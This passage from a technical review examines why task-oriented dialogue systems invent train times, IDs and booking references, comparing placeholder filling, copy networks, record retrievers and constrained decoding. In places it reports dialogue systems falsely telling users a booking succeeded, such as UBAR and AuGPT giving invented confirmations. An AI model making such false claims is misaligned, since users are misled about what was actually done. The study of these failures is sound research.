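- **Annotations from the database:** the label contains a value that nobody mentions at any point. A user asks for the hospital's address, and the label adds "acute medical assessment unit" as the department.
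- **Typos:** the user asks for a table at 5:00, and the label says 15:00.
- **Implicit time processing:** the clerk has adjusted a time without saying so.

Besides rounding times to the quarter hour, clerks sometimes allowed a margin. In one conversation, a user wants a taxi to reach the Golden Wok by 11:00, when they have a table booked, and the label sets the arrival limit at 10:45. Allowing a quarter of an hour is sensible, but the user never said 10:45, and other clerks recorded the time as stated. A model trained on both kinds of label has no consistent rule to learn. These adjustments matter most for trains. A model that learned to subtract 15 minutes would turn "arrive by 16:15" into 16:00, and the search would leave out a train that arrives at 16:05.

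These errors are in belief states, so the direct effect of training a model on them would be wrong queries. Zang and colleagues counted the bad labels but did not measure how many wrong times each type of error causes. Their corrections also missed some errors. Qian and colleagues later found a conversation labelled with a Monday hotel stay although nobody had mentioned Monday.

*DKAF* (2023) provides a more direct test by editing databases to agree with the training conversations that contradict them. In an artificial set of restaurant conversations with such contradictions, 239 insertions and 207 deletions reduced the share of inconsistencies from 35.8% to 2.8%. SimpleTOD's dialogue accuracy was 8.6% higher after training on the repaired data. This is experimental evidence that contradictory examples harm a dialogue model, though dialogue accuracy counts every kind of mistake, not only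 invented values. Conversations written by people were harder to repair, and in one such set inconsistencies fell from 23% to 6.94%.

Models can also produce more unsupported statements than their training data contain. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, tested this on open conversation, where people chat about a topic and have a short text to draw on. In each of three datasets, two linguists examined 200 human replies and 200 replies from each of three trained models. The figures are the percentages of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported by the text:

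| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| TopicalChat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2's rate was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than the human rate. CTRL, which its developers had trained to stay close to the text, had a much lower rate than people on Wizard of Wikipedia. But 42% of its replies there were uncooperative, and most of those copied large parts of the text without answering the other person.

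These percentages are a poor guide to how often a booking system invents a time, because most of the unsupported human replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experience, which are normal in a chat but out of place in a timetable enquiry. They are still useful because they show that a model can amplify a fault in its training data.

Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons for the amplification but leave testing them to others. One is exposure bias. During training, the network always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own, so one wrong token can lead to more. If it writes 14:01 as the departure time, it might then give an arrival time that fits 14:01. Another is random sampling. If a network gives 13:01 a probability of 0.95, it will always write 13:01 when it takes the most probable token, but when it samples from all the tokens, it will write something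 else one time in twenty.

### Errors passed on from the belief state

A wrong belief state can lead a model to describe the wrong train accurately, as with TR4190, but it can also lead the model to invent a train. If SimpleTOD adds Cambridge as the destination and the search then finds no trains, the model has no record to base its reply on and is more likely to invent one. BART's 56% joint goal accuracy means 44% of turns had at least one wrong slot, although many of these errors would not have changed the search results.

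ChatGPT's Success rate rose when Hudeček and Dušek supplied correct belief states. The increase measures how much harm wrong queries do overall, but not how many of the failures involved a fabricated detail.

Some MultiWOZ models receive only the number of matching trains, not their records. Even with a perfect belief state, these models have no train time to copy, so they depend on placeholders.

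### Large models with the records in their prompt

Even with the search results in its prompt, a current large language model still generates its reply token by token, and, as in earlier models, no rule forces a time to match a database record. The causes of invented times in earlier models also apply to current ones, but to different degrees.

| Cause | Evidence | Does it apply when the records are in the prompt? |
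|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit in a copied value | Arithmetic with an assumed error rate | Possible, because the model still generates the digits |
| Values from two records | Faulty replies from small networks | Possible whenever the results list several trains |
| Memorised values | Experiments that replaced the values | Plausible, mainly if a value is missing from the results |
| Unsupported values in training data | One repair experiment, plus audits | Depends on the conversations used to train the model |
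| Wrong belief state | Experiment that supplied correct belief states | Yes, as wrong inputs to a tool call |
| Scoring that rewards guessing | Proof and a survey of benchmarks | Yes, mainly if the search gives no clear answer |

The experiments on memorised values used networks with at most a few hundred million parameters, trained on one set of conversations. A large model has learned from far more varied text, and most of the timetables it receives will be new to it, so it has much more practice at using information from its input. That should make both memorised values and mixed records rarer. It would be wrong to apply the 29-point fall in BART's accuracy, or the 49.5% in the attention example, to a 2026 model.

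Kalai and colleagues note that a model with a search tool is still rewarded for guessing, because the search may not produce a confident answer. A failed or empty search also leaves the model without a record to copy at a point where its reply would normally include a train ID and a time. In the experiments for *When the Database Fails*, all six families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, invented some details under such conditions.

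## Do placeholders filled in from the database prevent invented details?

Most of the causes above arise only when the network writes the time or ID itself. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers building systems for MultiWOZ usually avoided this by having the network write placeholders, as in "[train_id] leaves at [leave_at]", which a program then fills in. But this protects only the details that have a placeholder, and only if the program fills each one from the right record.

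### How AuGPT writes a reply

Kulhánek, Hudeček and colleagues (2021), in *AuGPT*, describe a typical system of this kind. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to write both the belief state and the reply. With the illustrative timetable, the request for a Friday train to Birmingham would go through these steps:

1. The network reads the conversation and writes the belief state as text: `train { arrive by = 16:15, day = friday, departure = cambridge, destination = birmingham new street }`. It takes the most probable token each time.
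2. A program reads this text and queries the database, which returns TR1408 and TR2716.
3. The program reduces the results to a count, "train 2 matches".
4. The network reads the conversation, the belief state and the count, and writes a reply with placeholders. Here it picks at random among the more probable tokens, which makes the wording more varied.
5. The program replaces the placeholders with values from the records and the belief state.

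The network never sees either train. In symbols, with c for the conversation, b for the belief state and r for the reply, Kulhánek and colleagues start from

p(r | c) = ∑_b p(r | Query(b), b, c) · p(b | c)

The query is deterministic, so b determines the records. Kulhánek and colleagues replace the reply r with the placeholder reply r̄, and the records with their count d_c, so the network only has to learn p(r̄ | d_c, b, c). This makes learning easier, because "TR2716" is rare in the training data but [train_id] appears in almost every offer of a train. The substitution is valid only if the program can always turn r̄ back into the right r. They call this assumption "perfect lexicalization" and report that it almost always held on MultiWOZ.

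Kulhánek and colleagues also trained the network to detect belief states and replies that don't fit the conversation. They corrupted half of the examples in each batch and trained a small classifier, attached to the network, to tell which ones were corrupted. Two of the corruptions came from an earlier system, SOLOIST, and replaced the belief state or the reply with one from elsewhere in the training data. They added a harder corruption that keeps the topic and the slots but changes every value. Friday might become Monday and 16:15 might become 09:30, so the classifier can't rely only on mismatched topics, such as a belief state about hotels in a conversation about trains.

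To test the task, they trained versions without it and measured Success on MultiWOZ and in 1,000 conversations with a simulated user:

| Version | Success on MultiWOZ 2.1 (%) | Success with simulated user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full AuGPT | 67.3 | 60.1 |
| SOLOIST's version of the task | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| No consistency task | 64.5 | 57.1 |

The task seems to help a little, but with 1,000 conversations per version, chance alone could plausibly produce a three-point difference in the simulated test. Success also does not measure how often the system invents values. The replies in training mostly contain markers in place of times, so the task can teach the network to keep its belief state consistent with the conversation, but not to check a departure time.

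Invented values were the most common error when expert annotators talked to the finished system, with 21 cases in 130 conversations. The next most common error, failing to ask for necessary information, occurred five times. In a competition, crowd workers talked to an earlier variant of AuGPT and judged 82.6% of its conversations successful, but the figure fell to 62.0% when the organisers also checked the information against the database. The winning system's figures were 79.4% and 70.2%. Kulhánek and colleagues concluded that AuGPT's main weakness was its use of the database, and suspected that the cause was the way they had put placeholders into the training data.

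### Ways for a wrong detail to get through

Before training, a program has to replace every value in the human replies with a marker. The code supplied with MultiWOZ finds values by matching text, so it misses some that are worded differently. If the record has 13:01 but the clerk wrote "one minute past one", the training reply becomes "[train_id] leaves at one minute past one". The network then learns the time as ordinary words, which it may later use for another train.

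Nekvinda and Dušek print replies from 13 systems to a user who asks about Cambridge University Botanic Gardens. One system, MarCo, called the gardens a nightclub. The human clerk's reply has a placeholder for the admission fee, but AuGPT wrote "4 pounds" as plain text and DoTS wrote that entry was free, so at least one of them was wrong. AuGPT had received only the number of database matches, and nobody had mentioned a fee, so it must have learned the figure in training.

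Even when every value has a marker, the program may fill the markers from the wrong record. TR1408 and TR2716 both match the request, and the belief state has no slot for "the later one". If the user chooses TR2716 and asks when it arrives, a program that always takes the first match will answer 13:44 instead of 15:44. A program that picked a match separately for each marker could combine TR1408 with 13:01, the kind of mixed-record error that placeholders should prevent. Developers can avoid both faults by storing the ID of the chosen train and filling all the markers from its record.

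The network can also write the wrong marker. "[train_id] leaves at [arrive_by]" would become "TR2716 leaves at 15:44", which takes the time from the right record but gives the train's arrival time as its departure time. The name "arrive by" can also mean either the train's arrival time or the user's deadline. A program that looked in the belief state first would tell the user that TR2716 arrives at 16:15, which is the deadline. AuGPT's markers name only the slot, so its program also relies on the topic that the network predicted. If the network predicted "taxi" in a reply about a train, the program could fill [departure] with the user's hotel.

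A belief state can also be out of date. If the user changes the trip from Friday to Saturday but the network leaves day = friday in place, the program will insert the details of a Friday train without raising an error. Values can also carry over between bookings. Kulhánek and colleagues print a conversation in which a user who had booked a train for one person requested a restaurant table, and AuGPT booked it for one without asking for the party size. Similarly, someone who had reserved a table for four could end up with four train tickets.

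That conversation ends with a message from AuGPT that reports a successful booking with the reference number 00000200, which Kulhánek and colleagues give as an example of an invented value. A [reference] marker is useful only if booking software has issued a reference to replace it.

Markers don't stop a system from falsely claiming that a booking succeeded, because the system writes that claim in ordinary words. In another conversation from Nekvinda and Dušek, a user asks to book a Chinese restaurant without giving a day, a time or the number of people. The human clerk asks for these details, but the system UBAR replies "okay, i have booked NAME, which is located at ADDRESS". A program could fill in both markers correctly and the sentence would still be false. "I have booked [train_id]" could be false in the same way.

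### Five styles of placeholder

These problems are hard to compare across systems because researchers inserted the placeholders in different ways. Nekvinda and Dušek found five styles among the 13 systems. Of the test replies that contained placeholders, only 17.52% were the same in every style.

In one reply in the data, an art gallery has free entry and its address is 13 Magdalene Street. The placeholder style used for the HDSA system keeps "free" as plain text, so the network can learn to write it for any attraction. UniConv's style keeps the house number, giving "13 [attraction_address]". LAVA's style replaces the number with "[value_count]", as if it were a number of search results, and replaces the gallery's postcode with "[restaurant_postcode]". A program that filled these placeholders literally could give the gallery a restaurant's postcode.

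Nekvinda and Dušek had source code for 12 of the systems, but only four came with scripts for filling in the values. The published code for the other eight left placeholders in the responses, as in "[train_id] leaves at [leave_at]", so nobody can tell whether these systems would have given the right train.

### Letting a network choose the values

Some researchers have replaced the filling program with a second network. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering*, used GPT-2 to write the placeholders and BERT, a language model designed for analysing text, to choose the values. At each position t, BERT reads the conversation and the reply so far, and produces a vector H. A final layer g turns the vector into a probability for every value in the database, plus a "null" option for ordinary words:

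P = softmax(g(H))

BERT picks whole values, so it can't change a digit in a time such as 13:01. But no database query limits its choice to trains that match the request, so it can pick another train's time. The final layer would also have no trained output for a departure time added to the timetable after training.

Yang and colleagues measured entity F1, which scores how well the values in a reply match those in the human reply. Their basic system scored 36.74, slightly above SimpleTOD's 35.80. When they reworded the users' messages in the test, its score fell to 11.33. The network had apparently learned to associate stock phrases such as "I need to" with common values such as "Cambridge". They then trained it to ignore those phrases and removed easy examples from the training data. The new version scored 30.98 on the original test and 29.89 on the reworded one. When they left conversations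 about trains out of the training data and tested it on them, it scored only 14.43.

An exact filling program would give the same answer however the user worded the request, provided the belief state stayed the same. It therefore looks clearly safer, though Yang and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly. Low F1 also overstates the problem, because a suitable train counts as an error if it differs from the clerk's choice.

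Large language models, at least older ones, have also done badly at filling in values. In *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026) removed the values from 950 MultiWOZ conversations and asked models to restore them from a database. GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, each made only 14% of the conversations fully consistent and got about 41% and 42% of individual values right, respectively. Always choosing the most common value for the slot made 6% of conversations fully consistent and got 23% of values right.

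This task was much harder than completing "[train_id] leaves at [leave_at]". Every gap had the same label, [MASK], and the users' requests had gaps too, so the models had to work out what each person wanted. The values also had to make statements such as "there are three restaurants" true. When Labruna and colleagues dropped the rule about exact numbers, the share of consistent conversations rose to 21%. The result supports having a program fill the gaps, but it is weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would misread a single train record.

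A language model may not write the placeholders reliably. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DIALIGHT*, gave GPT-3.5 a list of placeholders and told it to use them instead of values. In a sample of 100 English conversations, its replies contained only 3.6% of the placeholders in the human versions. GPT-3.5 received only a summary of the database search, such as "attraction has one result found", so if it wrote a train time instead of a placeholder, it had no record to copy the time from.

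### What placeholders make difficult

Placeholder systems also tend to sound repetitive. Nekvinda and Dušek counted 25,212 different three-word sequences in the human replies in the test conversations, but only 5,843 in AuGPT's replies and 315 in those of another system, HDNO. Placeholders cannot be the whole explanation, because the human replies in this comparison had them too. The three systems with the least varied replies, including HDNO, had all used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from a score for its replies.

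However, markers limit what a reply can explain. To write "TR1408 and TR2716 cost the same, but TR1408 arrives two hours earlier", a system needs separate markers for each train. The network's input also has to show that the prices are equal, which "train 2 matches" does not. For a system to give the total price of three tickets, a developer has to write code that calculates it and provide a marker such as [total_price]. Each new kind of comparison or calculation needs more code.

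Some newer systems have therefore dropped placeholders. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes LUSTER, which gives a language model descriptions of the matching records and lets it write the values directly. This removes the filling step and makes it easier to switch to a newer language model, but the model then has to copy every ID and time correctly.

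### When the booking software displays the details

Tool-calling systems can keep the main advantage of placeholders without putting markers in the sentence. The model selects TR2716 by its ID, and the application displays the train's times and price on a card. After a booking, the software can display the reference it has just issued. A list of cards can also show several trains side by side.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, now supports this kind of display. MCP Apps, announced in January 2026, let a tool supply its own interactive panel for the chat window (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A railway's booking tool could use such a panel to show booking confirmations.

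The model still has to supply a valid ID. *COMPASS* (2025), a benchmark for AI travel agents, requires each recommendation to include a message for the user and a separate list of package IDs. Each ID refers to an exact combination of details such as the hotel, dates and flight. A validation tool checks that every package exists before the agent recommends it. A similar check would catch TR9041, which is not in the timetable, but it would accept TR1408, a real train, even if the user had asked for TR2716.

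The most detailed recent test comes from Airbnb's customer support assistant. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, describe a change from one model that did everything to two models with separate jobs. A large model now chooses which reservation or action is relevant, such as a cancellation form, and a smaller one writes the message. The software checks the selected IDs and refuses to display a card that the large model did not choose. To compare the designs, they ran both on the same past requests, using samples of about 1,000:

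| Measure | One model (%) | Two models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an invented action | 2.14 | 0.0 |
| Reservation cards shown that were correct | 8.3 | 89.1 |
| Needed reservation cards that the system showed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Errors in attributing the user's data in the message | 0.12 | 6.19 |
| Score for style and tone | 76.2 | 68.5 |

The count of zero invented actions includes only those that would have reached the user. The software blocks invalid action IDs, so the model could still have proposed some. The old system also displayed cards, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing a card, not cards with plain text. The rise from 8.3% to 89.1% is still large, and Zhao and colleagues attribute it to making the selection a separate step. However, the new system more often showed no card when the user needed one.

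Problems remained in the written message. Some of the 6.19% were correct statements with incomplete references to the data, but in others the model supplied a value that was not in its input. The software rejects references to nonexistent fields, but it can miss a wrong value for a real field. In a train booking, for example, the departure-time field could be valid while the message gave the time as 13:10 instead of 13:01. The rate of "false promises", which Zhao and colleagues tracked separately, was 1.2% with both designs.

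Their test covered support for accommodation bookings and did not count invented times or booking references. No published test seems to have measured how often a train-booking assistant with software-rendered confirmations gives a wrong detail.

Having the model write less can reduce the remaining risk. The developer documentation for Model Context Protocol recommends telling the model that the user can already see the panel, so that it does not describe the contents again. If the model describes them anyway, a passenger could see 13:01 in the panel and 13:10 in the message beneath it.

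## Can a network learn to copy from the right record?

Placeholder systems need labelled belief states and a program with a rule for every placeholder. Starting in 2017, some researchers tried to avoid both requirements by training a network to read the database and copy values into its reply. The early networks could copy a value exactly but often took it from the wrong record. Later designs choose a record first, or limit what the network can write.

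### Pointing at a value

The in-car network of Eric and colleagues chooses between ordinary words and database entries. When it chooses an entry, a program looks up the value. The network in *Mem2Seq* (Madotto, Wu and Fung, 2018) instead copies the text of the value directly.

Mem2Seq puts the words of the conversation and the database triples into one list, called the memory. It reads the memory several times, and each reading adds what it found to the vector that guides the next one. At each step of the reply, the network calculates two sets of probabilities, one for the words in its vocabulary and one for the items in the memory. If the most probable item in the memory is the sentinel, an extra item that signals that the next word is not there, the network writes a word from its vocabulary. Otherwise, it copies the most probable item. For example, it would copy "5 miles" whole from the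 triple (The Westin, distance, 5 miles), so it can't change the digit while copying.

If the correct word appears several times in the memory, the training label for this pointer is always its last position. TR1408 and TR2716 both cost £75.10, so a label for TR2716's price could point to the record for TR1408. The network would then be learning to copy the right price from the wrong record.

In one conversation, a driver has heard about the Palo Alto Cafe and asks for its address. Mem2Seq gives the right distance and the right street. A network with attention but no pointer gives the address of The Westin and a distance of 3 miles, which no place in the table has. Mem2Seq was less reliable over whole conversations. In a set of artificial restaurant bookings with values not in the training data, its best version got 84.5% of replies exactly right, but only 2.3% of conversations had no mistakes.

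*Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, 2019) describes a successor, GLMP, which first writes a sketch of the reply with gaps for the values. One pointer filters the memory for the whole reply, and another picks a value for each gap. This resembles a placeholder system, except that a network fills the gaps and can still pick a value from the wrong record.

### Choosing one record first

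In 2019, Qin and colleagues added a component called the KB-retriever, which chooses one record before the network writes anything. In the Valero example, a driver asks for the petrol station's address. The correct address, 200 Alester Ave, is in row 4 of eight, and the hospital's, 899 Ames Ct, is in row 5.

The retriever adds up the vectors of the words in the conversation to get a vector q. It adds up the vectors of the values in each row j to get a vector rⱼ. It then compares them:

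π = softmax(qᵀR)

m = ∑ⱼ πⱼ r′ⱼ

a = softmax(W(m + q))

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. R contains all the row vectors, r′ⱼ is a second vector for the same row, and W is a set of learned weights. The first line estimates how relevant each row is, the second mixes the rows in those proportions, and the third gives the final probability of each row. The full network reads the table three times before computing the third line. Row 4 should get the highest probability here because it contains "gas station".

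The retriever keeps only the most probable row:

tⱼ = 1 if aⱼ is the highest probability, and 0 otherwise

All five of Valero's values now have a 1, and every value in the hospital's row has a 0. The network makes this choice once for the whole reply. While writing, it only has to choose a column k, such as the address or the distance:

cₖ = W₂ tanh(W₁[kₖ, h])

Here kₖ is the vector of the column's name, h summarises the reply so far, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. After "Valero is located at", the address column should have the highest score. Finally, the network multiplies the two results and adds them to the scores of the ordinary words:

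vⱼₖ = tⱼ × cₖ

o = U[h, h′] + v

Suppose the address column scores 5. Then 200 Alester Ave gets 1 × 5 = 5, and 899 Ames Ct gets 0 × 5 = 0. In the 2017 design, the two addresses would have competed directly. At this point in the sentence, Qin and colleagues' trained network gives Valero's address a probability of 81.7%, its name 7.1%, its type 5.2%, the traffic report 4.3% and the distance 1.7%.

A value with an added score of zero is still possible, because softmax gives every score some probability. If everything else were equal, a score of 5 would make Valero's address about 148 (e⁵) times as likely as the hospital's.

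Training the retriever was difficult because the data do not show which row the human assistant used. Qin and colleagues guessed the row by counting how many of each row's values appear in the conversation. For example, Valero's row has four matches, while the row for Teavana, a tea shop, has one because it also has a road block nearby. Qin and colleagues labelled only one row per conversation, which suits a driver asking about one place but not a passenger comparing trains TR1408 and TR2716.

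Their second method trains the retriever together with the rest of the network. Keeping exactly one row blocks the corrections that training sends back, so during training they replaced the ones and zeros with an approximation called Gumbel-softmax:

t̃ⱼ = exp((log aⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / ∑ᵢ exp((log aᵢ + gᵢ)/τ)

The term gⱼ is random noise, and τ controls how sharp the choice is. With a small τ, nearly all the weight goes to one row, but corrections can still pass through. Training started from the guessed labels, and then both parts were trained together.

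### How often the values matched

Qin and colleagues tested consistency on navigation replies that contained several database values. A reply counted as consistent if all its values came from the row that their counting method picked for the conversation. People also rated the replies for correctness.

| Network | Consistent replies (%) | Correctness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy network | 21.2 | 4.14 |
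| Mem2Seq | 38.1 | 4.29 |
| DSR | 70.3 | 4.59 |
| KB-retriever, guessed labels only | 65.8 | 4.53 |
| KB-retriever, trained jointly | 72.1 | 4.64 |

The retriever did far better than Mem2Seq, but it had less of an advantage over DSR. DSR, a 2018 network, reads the table using an internal summary of what the user wants and does not commit to one row. It beat the retriever trained only on guessed labels and trailed the jointly trained version by just 1.8 points. Choosing a single row may therefore explain only part of the improvement since Mem2Seq.

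Even the best version failed in 27.9% of these replies. Some of the failed replies may have taken every value from a single row other than the labelled one.

Consistency also fell as Qin and colleagues increased the number of rows in the table from one to five. A train timetable can contain thousands of records, so the problem may be worse in train booking. This is a good reason to narrow the search before the network selects a record.

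The method assumes that one record is enough for a reply. In the test data, a single row contained every database value in 95% of navigation replies, 80% of weather replies and 90% of replies in CamRest, a set of restaurant conversations. Most of the weather exceptions did not need a second row. In one, the assistant says that it isn't rainy and the table lists "sunny", so the reply follows from the table but copies nothing from it. If such cases count as supported, the weather figure rises to 99%. Train enquiries probably fit the assumption less well, since replies such as "two trains fit" and "the earlier one costs the same" depend on several records.

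A consistent reply can also describe the wrong record. In their 2021 work on contradictions, Qin and colleagues show a conversation about a Whole Foods shop in which DF-Net, a network from 2020, answers "mandarin roots is located at 271 springer street". Another table from the in-car data lists the Mandarin Roots restaurant at that address, so the name and the street probably matched, but the driver had asked about a different place. A train booking system would make the same mistake if it replied "TR1408 leaves at 11:01" when the user had chosen TR2716. If a retriever picks the wrong row, the details will all be wrong but will agree with each other, so the passenger will see no mismatch that might reveal the mistake.

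### Storing the database in the network's weights

Madotto, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach in *Learning Knowledge Bases with Parameters for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* and trained the network to memorise the database. One reason was that a MultiWOZ conversation together with the full database could reach 23,730 tokens, and the version of GPT-2 they used accepts at most 1,024.

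Researchers turned training conversations into templates by replacing the values with markers. They queried the database for every set of values that would fit each template, then filled in the markers with each set to make new conversations. For trains, 59 templates produced 30,149 conversations. After training on the new conversations, GPT-2 answered without any database in its input.

The table shows the change in Entity F1:

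| Topic | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with memorised database |
|---|---|---|
| Attractions | 15.11 | 43.32 |
| Restaurants | 25.62 | 37.10 |
| Hotels | 23.56 | 33.44 |
| Trains | 23.30 | 23.79 |

Memorising helped with every topic except trains, where it made almost no difference. A plausible reason is that train records are numerous and nearly identical. Entity F1 may also understate progress, because it penalises suitable trains that differ from the clerk's choice.

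Human judges found that 73.4% of the database values in the memorising network's replies were correct. The figure was 55.9% without the extra training and 96.9% for people. DAMD, a system that writes placeholders, scored 68.0% after a program filled them in. Memorising was therefore competitive in 2020, but about a quarter of the values were wrong.

The method is poorly suited to timetables that change. Each conversation in the in-car data has its own table, so Madotto and colleagues had to retrain the network for every test conversation. This took an average of 469 generated conversations for navigation and 6,629 for weather, an amount of training they call substantial. If a railway moved TR2716 to 13:10, a database query would return the new time as soon as someone edited the record. A network that had memorised 13:01 would keep giving that time until it was retrained, and might sometimes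 give it afterwards.

### Retrieval with pretrained language models

Later systems went back to looking up records, but used language models already trained on large amounts of text. *Q-TOD* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses the language model T5 to turn the conversation into a short search request in ordinary English. If a user first wants an eastern European restaurant in the south and then changes to Chinese, T5 writes "find an expensive chinese restaurant in the south part of the city". The request omits the outdated cuisine, much as an accurate belief state would. A separate search model finds three records, and T5 writes the reply from them and the conversation.

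Q-TOD handled large tables much better. When Tian and colleagues enlarged the in-car tables from about eight records to 1,024, its Entity F1 fell only from 71.11 to 67.96. Passing three records to T5 gave a slightly better score than passing five, and passing one gave the worst.

Finding the right records did not guarantee an accurate reply. In one test, a user wanted a moderately priced two-star hotel. The search returned the two that fit, the Ashley Hotel and Lovell Lodge. Q-TOD correctly said there were two, but then asked "Would you like to stay in the north or the centre?" even though both are in the north.

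Tian and colleagues tested the benefit of better retrieval by giving the network the correct records for the in-car conversations. Entity F1 rose by only 0.85 points for the smaller T5 model and 2.76 for the larger one, leaving both below 77. Better retrieval alone could not close the remaining gap, some of which reflects acceptable replies that differ from the human reply.

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Grained Knowledge Retrieval for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog*, trained the search and the writing together in a system called MAKER. It turns the conversation C and each record E into vectors and scores the match by multiplying them:

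s = Enc(C)ᵀ Enc(E)

MAKER keeps the highest-scoring records, removes columns that seem irrelevant, and passes the rest to T5. If T5 attends strongly to a record while producing the values in a training reply, the search model learns to rank that record higher.

MAKER scored 54.72 on MultiWOZ with seven relevant records per conversation and 52.12 with the records from all the conversations combined. DF-Net's score fell further, from 35.10 to 27.31. These tests covered restaurants, hotels and attractions, but not trains.

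Wan and colleagues also compared search methods while keeping the same writing model. Keyword search found the place named in the reply only 26.32% of the time, against 86.47% for MAKER, but its Entity F1 was just 3.49 points lower (45.56 against 49.05). The small gap suggests that the writing model got many values from somewhere other than the retrieved record. Some probably came from the conversation, which often already contains the area or price range, and others may have come from memory.

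Both systems give the writing model several records and let it generate each value freely, so they lack the KB-retriever's safeguard against pairing one record's name with another's address.

### Copying from earlier conversations

A network can also copy whole sentences that people wrote. In *AARGH! End-to-end Retrieval-Generation for Task-Oriented Dialog*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2022) built a system that finds a human reply from a similar training conversation and uses it as a hint for writing its own. They hoped to make replies more varied and reduce invented content. The hint and the reply both contain placeholders for the train's details, which still come from the database.

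During training, they sometimes replaced the hint with the correct reply, which teaches the network to trust hints. They compared replacing it 5% of the time with replacing it 40% of the time:

| Measure | No hints | 5% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform (%) | 77.0 | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| Success (%) | 66.4 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| Hints copied unchanged (%) | – | 14.2 | 85.0 |
| Replies that people ranked last of four (%) | 10.4 | 6.1 | 24.6 |

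The version that copied most had the best automatic scores, but people ranked it last most often. In one conversation, a user asks for a taxi to Yippee Noodle Bar by 9:45, and the system asks for the destination, which the user has already given. Some hints also contained values that the placeholder program had missed, so copying a hint could give a passenger details from an old conversation.

### Restricting what the network can write

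A stricter method limits which tokens the program can choose at each step. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, a 2020 paper, describes it for Wikipedia article titles. The program stores all the valid titles in a prefix tree, in which each branch is a permitted continuation of the text so far. A tree for about six million titles takes up roughly 600 megabytes, so a timetable would fit easily.

If A is the set of tokens that the tree allows next, the program uses these probabilities:

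p′(y) = p(y) / ∑_{z∈A} p(z) if y is in A, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a search has returned TR1408 and TR2716, and each digit is a token. After "TR", the tree allows only "1" or "2". If the network gives "9" a probability of 0.7, "1" a probability of 0.2 and "2" a probability of 0.1, the program discards "9" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.3. This gives "1" about 0.67 and "2" about 0.33. If the program takes "1", only "408" can follow.

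The program has kept the network from producing the nonexistent TR9041, but if the user chose TR2716, it has replaced an obvious error with a plausible one. Keeping several partial IDs and comparing them when complete, as the Wikipedia system does with titles, makes a wrong first digit less harmful, but it gives the network no information about which train the user meant.

How much the restriction guarantees depends on what the tree contains. It could allow any value in the search results, or only the value of the required slot in one chosen record:

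| Error | Any value in the results | One slot of one record |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent ID | Prevented | Prevented |
| ID and time from different trains | Possible | Prevented |
| Arrival time given as departure time | Possible | Prevented if the slot is right |
| Details of a train the user did not choose | Possible | Possible |
| False "no trains" | Possible | Possible |
| False confirmation | Possible | Possible |

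Either version would also block correct values that appear in no record, such as the total price of three tickets or "1:01 PM" for 13:01, unless developers added them to the tree.

The guarantee also covers only what the program checks. *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019) describes a network that writes a label around each detail and a program that rejects labels that do not match the planned reply. The network sometimes wrote an unplanned detail without a label, and the program allowed it.

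Wan and colleagues describe a closer match for database dialogue, a 2022 system called ECO. It uses a prefix tree to restrict the record name it generates before writing the reply. ECO's Entity F1 on MultiWOZ was 40.87, below the 54.72 of MAKER, which has no such restriction. The two systems differ in many other ways, and Entity F1 does not count invented names separately, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the tree worked.

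The clearest evidence comes from *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (2022), which restricts whole sentences with a grammar. The system first runs the user's request as a small program, and the grammar allows only sentences that fit the result. Without the restriction, about a fifth of the language model's replies contained false statements, even though the model had the result in its input. The restricted model was significantly more truthful and about as grammatical. It was occasionally less helpful, replying only "Looks like it" where a more specific answer was possible.

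*ReFactX* (2025) answers questions by extending the prefix tree to facts in a large knowledge base. When asked when the film director Danny Boyle was born, the unrestricted model began a fact with "born" and completed it wrongly. The tree did not allow that word, so the model had to continue with "date", which led to the correct fact. Because each branch holds a complete fact, the model cannot attach one person's date of birth to another person's name. If train records were stored this way, it could not attach TR1408's departure time to TR2716 either. However, the model still chooses which fact to retrieve. It also writes its reasoning around the facts without the restriction, so it could retrieve 13:01 correctly and then write 13:10 in the next sentence.

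## What do the standard benchmark scores miss?

Researchers compare most dialogue systems using a few automatic scores. Some measure how closely a reply resembles one written by a person, and others check whether the system offered something suitable. None directly counts fabricated details, and a reply that names an invented train can get the same score as a correct one.

### Comparing a reply with the clerk's

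Suppose the human clerk wrote "TR2716 leaves at 13:01 and arrives at 15:44". BLEU measures how many word sequences a model's reply shares with the clerk's:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the n-word sequences in the model's reply that also occur in the clerk's, and B is a penalty for replies that are too short. If the model writes the same sentence with 13:10 in place of 13:01, it matches 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 1/16, so BLEU is 0.5, which papers usually print as 50. The reply "The 13:01 train, TR2716, gets in at 15:44" is correct but scores 0, because it shares no three-word sequence with the clerk's.

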